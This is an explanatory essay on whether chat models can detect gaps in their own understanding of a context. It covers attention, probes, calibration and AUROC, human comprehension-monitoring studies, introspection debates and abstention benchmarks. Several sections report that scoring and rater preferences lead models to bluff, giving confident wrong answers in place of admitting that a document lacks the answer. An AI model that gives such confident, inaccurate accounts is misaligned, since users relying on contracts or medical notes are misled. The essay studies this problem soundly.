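# Whether chat models can monitor their own understanding of context

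## How chat models use context, and the claim that they cannot check their own understanding

A chat model is a large language model (a neural network that predicts the next piece of text) that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A chat model answers from its context, which is everything it receives before it replies: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the latest message. People use these models to read contracts, patient notes and long email threads, where a misreading does the most harm if the reply contains no sign of it.

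Human readers often notice when they have not understood a paragraph, and reread it. Psychologists call this monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Researchers often say that chat models have no built-in metacognition. Whether they are right depends on what "built-in" means, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### From a question to a reply

Suppose a user pastes in a notice, "The library opens at nine on weekdays. Parking is free," and asks, "When does it open on Saturday?" The notice doesn't give Saturday hours, and the model should reply with that fact instead of answering "At nine."

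Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It joins the system prompt, the notice and the question into a single sequence, with special tokens marking where each part begins. On every later turn, it feeds the conversation so far into the model again, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick explain in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025). The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and reply together, that the model can process at once. When a conversation exceeds the window, the oldest tokens drop out, unless the software has summarised them or stored them for later retrieval.

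The model turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand in a large model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer revises every hidden state in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward step reworks each token's list separately. Engineers call this design the transformer.

Attention works by matching. From each hidden state the layer computes three shorter lists, a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into weights:

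weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum runs over all tokens up to i. The layer mixes the values in proportion to these weights and adds the result to token i's hidden state. In the library question, the state at "it" can pick up information from "library", and the state at "Saturday" from "weekdays" and "nine". After many layers, a hidden state carries far more information than the token it started from. Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe the lower layers as capturing word order and grammar, and the higher ones as extracting meaning.

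The attention weights in the formula always add up to 1 across the available tokens, whether or not any of those tokens holds the answer. Attention therefore contains no value that falls to zero when the notice has no information about Saturdays.

At the last token, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. For example, "At" might have a probability of 0.6 and "The" 0.3. If the software draws "At", the reply will probably continue with "nine". If it draws "The", the reply may become "The notice gives only weekday hours." These probabilities express uncertainty only about the next token. A flat distribution may mean that the notice does not answer the question, or just that the same answer could be phrased in many ways.

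Training sets the parameters behind all these steps. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which amounts to raising the probability of each token that actually came next. The product is a base model. Post-training turns it into a chat model, partly through example conversations and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which replies human raters prefer.

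### Reading and changing hidden states

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can record its hidden states and search them for information. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier. To find out whether hidden states register a missing answer, a team might assemble several thousand pairs of documents and questions, half of them answerable. It would run each pair through the model and save the hidden state h at the last token of the question, from one chosen layer. It would then fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that

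σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the answerable questions and near 0 for the rest, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on pairs outside the fitting data, the hidden states contain information about answerability that a very simple calculation can extract. The model may still produce its replies without drawing on that information at all. A probe can also latch on to an accident of the data, such as the unanswerable documents being shorter.

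Researchers can test whether the information affects the model's behaviour by adding a vector, a list of numbers as long as a hidden state, to the hidden states. This is called activation steering. They could average the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtract the average for answerable ones to get a vector v. While the model processes a new question, they replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where α controls the size of the change. If the model then replies that the answer is missing even from documents that contain it, adding v changes its behaviour. But a large α can produce hidden states that no real text would produce, and the model's behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works.

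The gap between a probe and the model it reads matters in practice. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a probe improved decisions about when a model should call an external tool. They point out that the improvement came from outside intervention, not from the model's own judgement.

### Three versions of the claim

The exact claim is that no part of the standard transformer, and no term in its training objective, has the job of estimating how well the model has understood its context. As a description of the design this is correct. Attention, the feedforward steps and the output probabilities all have other jobs, and the loss contains nothing about comprehension. But people who repeat the claim often mean something stronger, so it helps to separate three statements:

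1. **No dedicated component.** Nothing in the design or the training objective exists for the purpose of estimating understanding.
2. **No learned signal.** Training has not produced anything in the hidden states or output probabilities that tracks understanding.
3. **No reliable report or use.** Whatever signal exists, the model does not dependably put it into words, or act on it by asking, rereading or declining to answer.

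A chat model could learn a signal for gaps in its context without having a component dedicated to detecting them. Transformers have no dedicated component for French grammar, but they learn to handle it because doing so helps them predict French text. Similarly, people often remark in writing that a letter gives no date, or ask which of two brothers a speaker means, and a model whose hidden states register such gaps will predict those remarks better. This makes a learned signal plausible, but it does not show that one exists or that it works well.

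*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides related evidence. It reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, so that roughly 70% of answers with 70% confidence are right. Researchers measure this confidence by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the replies by meaning and calculating the share that agree. Pretraining scores only single tokens, so it doesn't explicitly train models to have this property. The paper's explanation is that if a model's confidence were systematically off, shifting its probabilities would lower the loss, so training that comes close to the minimum loss tends to remove such errors.

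That result undercuts any argument that a model has no signal of its own understanding because it has no component for monitoring it. It does not settle whether models can monitor their understanding of context, because it concerns whether answers are right, not whether the model has taken in a document. The researchers also had to draw many samples and sort them, whereas a model in ordinary conversation produces one reply and has no counts from sorted samples in its context.

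A model may have a learned signal of its own uncertainty and still not report it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review studies that measured models' confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the models. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, so some of the information at the output layer was missing from the stated confidence. A model can also express doubt with no signal behind it, by imitating phrases common in human writing, such as "I may be missing something here."

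### Who makes the claim, and in which version

Sethi (2026), who proposes a design with self-monitoring added, calls current systems "fundamentally unaware". Taken literally, this means they have neither a dedicated self-monitoring component nor a learned signal that tracks their understanding, but an argument from the design alone cannot rule out a learned signal.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick also argue from how models are built, but more cautiously. They say a model handles a conversation as one long string of tokens and has nothing like the mechanisms human speakers use to keep track of what they have agreed on. They are inclined to think the resulting limits cannot be overcome even in principle, but they don't rule out the possibility. Their examples are constructed, and one shows the risk of inferring behaviour from design and training. They write that a model cannot be persuaded to adopt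 a sarcastic tone without jailbreaking (tricking it past its safety training), but ordinary chat models adopt one on request.

Psychologists usually hold that human confidence rests on a second-order representation, an internal state that evaluates another internal state, such as "that answer was a guess". Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not form such states unless designers build them in or a prompt explicitly calls for them. But if asking "how sure are you?" is enough to make a model evaluate itself, the lack of a built-in second-order representation is not much of an obstacle to self-monitoring.

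Griot and colleagues (2025) argued from test results instead. Their benchmark, MetaMedQA, consists of multiple-choice medical questions, some of which contain fictional concepts, malformed wording or altered answer options, so a model has to recognise when a question has no good answer. The models they tested did this badly, and they concluded that language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning. Because the benchmark scores only behaviour, low scores are good evidence that the models don't reliably report or use information about such problems, but they don't show whether the models' hidden states contained that information.

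Newer models also score much better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) describes a rerun of the benchmark's 1,373 items on two OpenAI models. Each model had to give an answer, a confidence score and a judgement on whether it needed more information.

| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing) | 0.582 | 0.819 |
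| Share of items with a missing answer that the model recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Share of unanswerable items that the model recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The smaller model's confidence is nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, while the larger model's is clearly informative. The study tested only two models, one of them a small budget version, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from size and how much from newer training. In these tests, gpt-5.5 still failed to detect about a third of the missing answers and more than two fifths of the unanswerable items, and its confidence in its wrong answers was high. The paper concludes that medical metacognition is a set of separate abilities that a model can have to different degrees, and the figures fit that better than a complete "lack" of metacognition.

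Hu, Zhang and colleagues make the version of the claim most relevant to context in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a position paper from November 2026. They argue that over a long interaction, a model's effective access to earlier turns decays while its expressed confidence stays high. The loss of access is partly due to attention. Models are worst at retrieving facts from the middle of the context, even though the tokens are still inside the window. If a user mentioned the library's Saturday hours forty turns earlier, the model might lose access to them but still answer "At nine" with the same confidence. Hu and colleagues connect this with models confidently contradicting facts from a few turns back and failing to recover from early mistakes in a conversation. They base their argument on earlier studies and report no new experiment to test it.

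Hu and colleagues therefore deny that chat models reliably report and use a signal of their own understanding. They come close to accepting that models learn such a signal, because they hold that base models are often well calibrated before post-training and write that "we just need to stop destroying" this calibration.

In contrast to all these, Liu and colleagues find the evidence mixed in their survey. They conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, and they cite many failures. GPT models largely failed to predict how well they would later remember material. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, could not tell how long its own reasoning was. Yet smaller models trained on R1's output kept reliable internal estimates of how far they had got through their reasoning. Leading models predicted their own success on tasks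 better than chance, and some models used their own confidence in a game that did not rely on self-reports.

Some of these results may not conflict. A model could learn an internal estimate of position without being able to report how long its reasoning has run, so the same family of models could pass one test and fail the other. The survey notes several similar cases, in which a model contained predictive information that did not change its behavior. Loose vocabulary adds to the confusion, since Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and some authors use the word for little more than revising a draft.

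### How training can discourage an admission

A model could have a usable signal of its own understanding and still not report a gap, because of what its training rewarded. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I can't tell", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I can't tell" scores zero. Guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses a quarter of a point, the same guess averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as "I can't tell", and any less likely guess loses points on average.

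In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations follow the first rule and that developers optimise their models to do well on them, so the models bluff like students in a hard exam. They propose changing how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored, because they think adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to bluff in place.

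Human preferences have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. It can then score a plausible invention higher than an admission of ignorance. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this preference may be one reason chat models seldom express uncertainty. Hu and colleagues point out that correcting the problem is difficult, because training a model to say "I don't know" risks making it withhold answers it could have given, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

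So a confident "At nine" is weak evidence about the hidden states behind it. Post-training may have left the confidence signal intact and taught the model to answer regardless, or it may have damaged the signal too. Hu and colleagues believe that damage is systematic. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes a milder case, from base and chat versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model. Relative to accuracy, the quality of the confidence signal fell only slightly after post-training, with the largest drop on science questions. Outsiders have little evidence about the leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues checked the technical reports of major releases since GPT-4, through GPT-5.5, and found no calibration figures.

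## What monitoring one's own understanding would require

Psychologists were studying how people notice their own failures to understand long before chat models existed, and researchers who test the models have borrowed many of their concepts. In 1979 the developmental psychologist John Flavell described cognitive monitoring, in which people check their own memory, comprehension and thinking, as a new area of research. In some of the early experiments, people read a flawed text and might or might not notice the flaw, which resembles the situation of a chat model with a flawed document in its context.

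### How well people notice that they have not understood

Markman (1979), in *Realizing that you don't understand*, gave elementary school children essays that contradicted themselves. Some contradictions were explicit. A library notice with this kind of contradiction might list the building as both open and closed on Saturdays. Others were implicit, as if the notice listed the library as closed at weekends but included a Saturday story hour there. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often, but even 12-year-olds judged a sizable share of plainly inconsistent essays comprehensible.

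Markman tested the obvious explanations for why the children missed the contradictions. They remembered the information when she probed for it, they could draw the necessary inferences, and they were not generally reluctant to question her. In later studies she had children repeat the sentences, so that they had both halves of the contradiction in mind at once, or warned them that the text contained a problem. She concluded that to notice an inconsistency, a reader has to store the statements, draw whatever inference connects them, hold the results together in working memory and compare them. Children in the third to sixth grades could do this but did not do it spontaneously. A chat model could similarly find a contradiction when a user asks it to look for one, but miss it while answering an ordinary question about the same document.

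Noticing can also be partial. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, filmed third and sixth graders as they read stories one sentence at a time. All the children slowed down at the inconsistent sentences, but the sixth graders were more likely to look back at them and to mention them afterwards. The younger children's reading times therefore reflected the problem even when the children neither acted on it nor reported it. The slowing may only have been the effort of fitting an awkward sentence into the story, so it is hard to decide when a sign like this counts as monitoring.

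Adults are not very good at judging their comprehension either. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes the usual experiment: people read several texts, rate their understanding of each, perhaps on a five-point scale, and then take a test. The researcher compares the ratings with the scores using the Goodman–Kruskal gamma,

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of texts in which the reader gave the higher rating to the text with the higher score, and D is the number in which the reader gave it to the text with the lower score. Guessing gives a gamma of 0 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Studies of children have found values of zero or lower. One study of adults found 0.27, which is typical. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension* puts the average across studies at about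 0.25 to 0.27. With a gamma of 0.27, readers put two texts in the right order about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

Readers judge their comprehension much more accurately if, some time after reading and before rating, they write down keywords that capture the gist of each text. Gamma then rises to about 0.70 in adults, who put about 85% of pairs of texts in the right order, and to about 0.40 in sixth graders. The texts and the reading are the same, so accuracy depends on what readers do before judging, and the low figures do not mark a fixed limit on what people can know about their own comprehension.

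One explanation for poor monitoring, which *How sure am I?* (2026) calls the poor comprehension theory, is that readers who have not formed a coherent picture of a text lack the internal feedback they need to judge how well they have understood it. They therefore don't notice that they have misread it, and are less inclined to reread it and correct the mistake.

### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) provides the standard terms for separating what a person notices from what they do about it. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the reverse flow, through which the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. The paper compares monitoring to listening on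 a telephone and control to speaking. Speaking doesn't reveal what is happening at the other end of the line, so control depends on monitoring for information.

Monitoring can also occur without control. Nelson and Narens call such a mechanism "spylike" and compare it to a time traveller who can observe history but is not allowed to change it. In the library example, a spylike model would detect that the notice has no Saturday hours but still answer "At nine".

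Even when monitoring guides control, it can guide it badly. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told college students to study items at their own pace until they were sure they could recall every one. On the test, the students recalled 49%. Presumably many had felt sure too early, though some may just have got bored, and Nelson and Narens say that the role of motivation needs more study.

They therefore recommend treating people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument. Early astronomers took what they saw through a telescope at face value, whereas a specialist in optics studies what the telescope shows correctly and what it distorts. Distorted reports still matter, because people act on them. Researchers can take the same approach to chat models and ask when a model's stated confidence is informative, without first deciding whether the model really has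 self-knowledge.

### Judging by cues

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argues that people infer how well they have learned something from cues, rather than by directly inspecting the strength of their memories. These cues include the apparent difficulty of the material, the conditions of study, and experiences such as familiarity or the ease with which something comes to mind. The accuracy of the judgment depends on how well the cues predict later performance.

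In Koriat's experiments, people studied pairs of words and judged how likely they were to recall the second word when shown the first. The difficulty of a pair affected their judgments about as much as their recall. Repeating the items, or showing them for longer, improved recall more than it raised the judgments, so people gave too little weight to how much they had studied. In an earlier experiment that Koriat describes, participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but had predicted the opposite. The related pairs seemed easy, and participants gave that more weight than the extra practice on the unrelated ones.

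These experiments tested memory for word pairs, which is a different task from understanding a document, but the general point still applies. A reader who judged comprehension by familiarity would feel confident about a contract full of standard phrases and could miss the one clause that departs from them.

Cues are often reliable enough to use. Koriat (2008) found that people do remember easily learned items better, so ease of learning is a sensible cue in many situations. But a cue misleads when it doesn't match what it stands for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry gives the example of hurried reasoning, in which people overlook something relevant and the fluency of their own responses creates an illusion of correctness. Chat models produce fluent text whether or not it is right, so fluency is an especially poor cue to a model's understanding, whether a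 user or the model itself is judging.

### Four requirements

Applied to a chat model and its context, this work suggests four requirements:

1. A signal. Something in the model or its outputs varies with how well it has understood the context.
2. A report. What the model says about its understanding depends on that signal.
3. Control. The model's behaviour changes with the signal, for example by asking a question, rereading or declining to answer.
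4. Strong introspection. The report has privileged access to the model's internal states and comes from a second-order representation of them.

The first three requirements are enough for a monitor that people can see and benefit from. The last matters only for the stronger claim that a model inspects its own processing.

To monitor its own understanding, a model needs an internal signal that varies with that understanding rather than with an incidental feature of the data, such as document length. A model can express doubt just by imitating human phrasing, so a cautious remark counts as a report of its understanding only if the remark depends on that signal. Researchers can test this by keeping the question fixed and changing whether the document answers it, or by altering the signal inside the model, and then checking whether the remark changes.

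Report and control can also each occur without the other. A model that rates its confidence at 20% and then answers "At nine" without qualification has reported the signal but not acted on it. Control without report occurs when a model acts on the signal by asking the user for the Saturday hours but doesn't mention its confidence.

### Privileged access and second-order representation

The two parts of strong introspection come from *Can LLMs Introspect?*, in which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments on whether models can report their internal states and judged the evidence insufficient.

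A self-report has privileged access if it depends on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal. Accurate self-reports are not enough to show this. For example, a model might rate its understanding of a hundred contracts, and the ratings might match its test scores fairly well. If a simple classifier given only the text of the contracts predicts those scores equally well, because dense contracts are hard for nearly everyone, then the model could have produced its ratings by judging the contracts, without consulting anything about its own reading of them.

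The same doubt arises with people. Koriat cites studies in which one participant's judgments of learning predicted moderately well what another participant would remember. Participants had no access to each other's memories, so part of the accuracy must have come from features of the material that make it easy or hard for everyone.

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is still not enough. A language model does everything through its hidden states, so a report's dependence on them does not distinguish introspection from any other task. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it reads the answer off its hidden states, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. A model might also predict its own behaviour by silently working out the answer it would give and then describing it. An outsider with only the prompt might be unable to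 match the prediction, but the model would only have done the original task and then read its hidden states once more.

They also require a second-order representation, a state that is about another of the model's internal states. They compare this to programming. An ordinary program uses the values in the computer's memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every transformer uses its hidden states in the ordinary way, but it is an open question whether any transformer also represents them as a reflective program represents its values.

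Another of their examples shows that accurate reports cannot settle this. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state (its length as a vector) passes a threshold. If tampering always lengthens the hidden state, the rule will detect tampering reliably. Its reports are true and depend on an internal state, but on their view nothing in the rule needs to represent the hidden state as a hidden state. A model that uses such a rule and a model that really monitors itself could give identical answers in an experiment.

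Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they list some evidence that would help. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to determine whether to hedge. It should also be separable from the cue that usually triggers it, which could be tested using cases with a high norm and no tampering, and cases with tampering and an ordinary norm. For document comprehension, an equivalent test would use long documents that are easy to follow and short ones that are confusing, to find out whether an apparent sense of confusion is really a response to length.

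### Whether self-knowledge can be inferred

Singh and colleagues contrast the strong view, that self-knowledge comes from looking inward, with two other accounts of how people know their own minds. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to work out what others think. The philosopher Alex Byrne holds that people answer questions about their beliefs by considering the world. For example, to find out whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining. Singh and colleagues accept that these inferential kinds of self-knowledge are easier to achieve, but they object to treating them as proof that a model inspects its own hidden states.

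Byrne's procedure fits the library example well. A model can find out whether it knows the Saturday hours by looking for them in the notice. If they are not there, it can conclude that it doesn't know. This requires no privileged access, since anyone else with the notice could reach the same conclusion, and it gives the user the warning they need.

Misreadings are a harder case. If the notice does give Saturday hours and the model has overlooked them, the text alone cannot reveal the mistake, because another reader might have found them easily. The judgment has to draw on something about this particular reading, which could be an internal signal or evidence the model produces by trying again. Researchers measure a model's confidence by questioning it repeatedly, and Steyvers and Peters compare this method to a theory of human confidence in which people feel sure when the candidate answers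 that come to mind agree. If a model answered twice and compared "At nine" with "At ten", it could infer that it had good reason to reread the notice. Repetition would not expose the mistake if the model misread the notice the same way every time, because its answers would agree.

Some philosophers have proposed a less demanding definition of introspection than Singh and colleagues use. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, discusses a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She rejects this account, arguing among other things that it captures only functional self-monitoring, which is common in complex systems that clearly do not introspect. She may well be right about introspection, but functional self-monitoring is what a person needs from a chat model that reads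 their medical notes. If the model reliably warns them when it has misread a dose, they can check the dose, whether or not the model is a subject that knows itself.

A useful monitor may not need strong introspection. Human judgments of learning seem to rest heavily on inference from cues, and people still use them to decide what to study. But a monitor built on cues needs testing in the conditions where people will rely on it, since one that works on one kind of document can fail unnoticed on another. A second-order representation might make a monitor more dependable in unfamiliar conditions, by tracking the misunderstanding itself instead of something that usually accompanies it, but experiments would have to show this.

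### Measuring confidence

If a model gives a confidence with each answer, researchers can compare those numbers with its results in two ways. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score from the rerun of MetaMedQA, is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1.

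Suppose a model answers ten questions about a document. It gets five right, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and five wrong, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Mean confidence is 7.9 / 10 = 0.79 and accuracy is 0.50, so the model is overconfident by 0.29 on average. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across rows, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is also 0.29, because the model is overconfident in every row. If the model were overconfident in some rows and underconfident in others, mean confidence could equal accuracy even though the calibration error was large.

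To calculate the AUROC, compare each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 5. So

AUROC = (13 + 7 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.66

The model ranks its answers somewhat better than chance but is badly overconfident. But ten answers are too few to show that the ranking reflects real ability. Randomly assigning the same ten confidence values to five right and five wrong answers would give an AUROC of 0.66 or higher about 27% of the time.

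Calibration and ranking can vary independently. Subtracting 0.29 from every confidence value would make average confidence match accuracy but leave the AUROC at 0.66. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. In Koriat's experiments, practice made participants more underconfident overall but better at telling which pairs they would recall. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5, an older model that had an AUROC of 0.778 on a multiple-choice test even though its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

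Which measure matters more depends on what the confidence is for. Someone with time to check three answers out of ten needs confidence scores that rank the answers well. If the decision is whether to act on a single answer about a drug dose, answers given with 90% confidence need to be right about 90% of the time.

Neither measure shows whether a model acts on its confidence. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tests this by having models answer a question and then choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. If the model in the worked example withdrew every answer with confidence below 0.8, it would withdraw two of its five wrong answers and one of its five right ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. Accuracy would rise from 50% on all ten answers to 57% on the seven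 it kept.

Cacioli tested 20 models on 524 items from areas such as learning, attention and social reasoning, so the results bear only indirectly on understanding documents. On the five groups of tasks where models could keep or withdraw their answers, eight models had an average difference of at least 15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five others kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, while DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though its accuracy was close to perfect. Cacioli describes the models that kept nearly everything as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model with no signal to monitor would behave the same way, and only a separate measurement, such as of its stated confidence or hidden states, could distinguish the two.

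Incentives also complicate the interpretation. In another of Cacioli's tasks, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.91 on the task and answered directly 98.6% of the time. A model with excellent knowledge of its own abilities could have made almost the same choices, though Cacioli reads Sonnet's choices as a failure to regulate its behaviour in advance.

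## Documents that do not contain the answer

The simplest test of whether a model monitors its understanding is to give it a document and a question that the document can't answer, as with the library notice that gives only weekday hours, and check whether the reply points out the gap. This situation is common in practice because many chat products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the context. The search often returns passages that are on the right subject but lack the answer.

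### What makes a context sufficient

When such a product gives a wrong answer, either the search missed the right passage or the model had the passage and failed to use it. To tell these cases apart, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question would be plausible given what the context contains.

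Software can apply this definition while a product is in use, because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Under this definition, a context can be sufficient even if it is false. For example, a notice with outdated Saturday hours is sufficient for the question about Saturday because it supports an answer.

A reader may combine facts from the context but may not invent links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to establish where Bob was born. It becomes enough if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information makes a context insufficient, and so can ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does.

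People labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by these rules. The pairs were deliberately hard, and the insufficient contexts often named the person or thing in the question. Joren and colleagues then looked for a model that could do the labelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for searching the context for the known answer. The team used Gemini to label three larger sets of questions.

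### Correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations

The three sets differ in how often the context is sufficient. FreshQA questions are about facts that change over time and come with web pages chosen to support the answers. Gemini rated 77% of these contexts sufficient. Musique questions require the reader to combine two to four facts, and HotpotQA questions draw on Wikipedia. Fewer than half of the contexts in each of these two sets were sufficient.

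Joren and colleagues gave the questions and contexts to four models from 2024, and another model sorted the replies into three groups: correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. "Hallucination" here covers every wrong answer, whether the model made something up or misread the text. The models are long out of date, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the pattern is still useful. These are the results on the 115 pairs with human labels:

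| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

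Every model abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, so something about the missing information affected their replies, but not enough to keep three of the four from answering more than a third of these questions wrongly. Only 52 of the 115 contexts were insufficient, so each of these questions counts for about two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

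Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any text in the context may make a model more confident, whether or not it helps.

These figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. They appear to come from FreshQA, where the answers change over time, so a model without documents has good reason to decline. Most of the FreshQA contexts were sufficient, so a model should abstain less once it has them. A model that declined every question without documents, and then only those with insufficient contexts, would go from abstaining on 100% of questions to 23%, which is close to what Gemini did. The wrong answers in the table are better evidence because they show what happened when the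 context was insufficient.

### Right answers from insufficient text

On the three larger sets, the stronger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient contexts. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models had already learned the answers in pretraining. But models still got many questions right after the researchers removed the ones that the models could answer with no documents.

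Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no or two-option questions. In others, the document supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context names the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model might supply from memory. Models also guessed the intended meaning of ambiguous questions, and sometimes the automatic rater was wrong about the context.

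When a document doesn't contain the answer, whether the model should decline depends on what the user wants. Someone asking a trivia question will be happy with an answer from the model's memory, but someone checking a contract needs to know what the contract says, and can't tell from the answer whether the model read the terms or guessed them correctly.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

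Because of these right answers, a system that declined every time the context was insufficient would throw away a good deal of correct work. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. For Gemini and GPT-4o, they got the confidence by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model repeatedly whether they were correct. A smaller model, FLAMe, supplied the sufficiency labels. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answers were wrong, which has the form

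p(wrong) = σ(b₀ − b₁c − b₂s)

where c is the model's confidence, s is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and σ is the same function as in a probe. The system declines when p(wrong) is above a threshold.

With made-up values b₀ = 2, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1, an answer with confidence 0.8 has a predicted chance of error of 0.20 if the context is sufficient and 0.40 if it isn't. With a threshold of 0.35, the system answers in the first case but not the second. If confidence rises to 0.95, the predicted chance of error with an insufficient context falls to 0.30, so the system answers. Lowering the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right.

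This method was usually more accurate than confidence alone when both answered the same share of questions. The gain was over 10 percentage points for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only the safest questions, and over 5 points for Gemini when it answered about 70%. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, probably because it got so few of those questions right that its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

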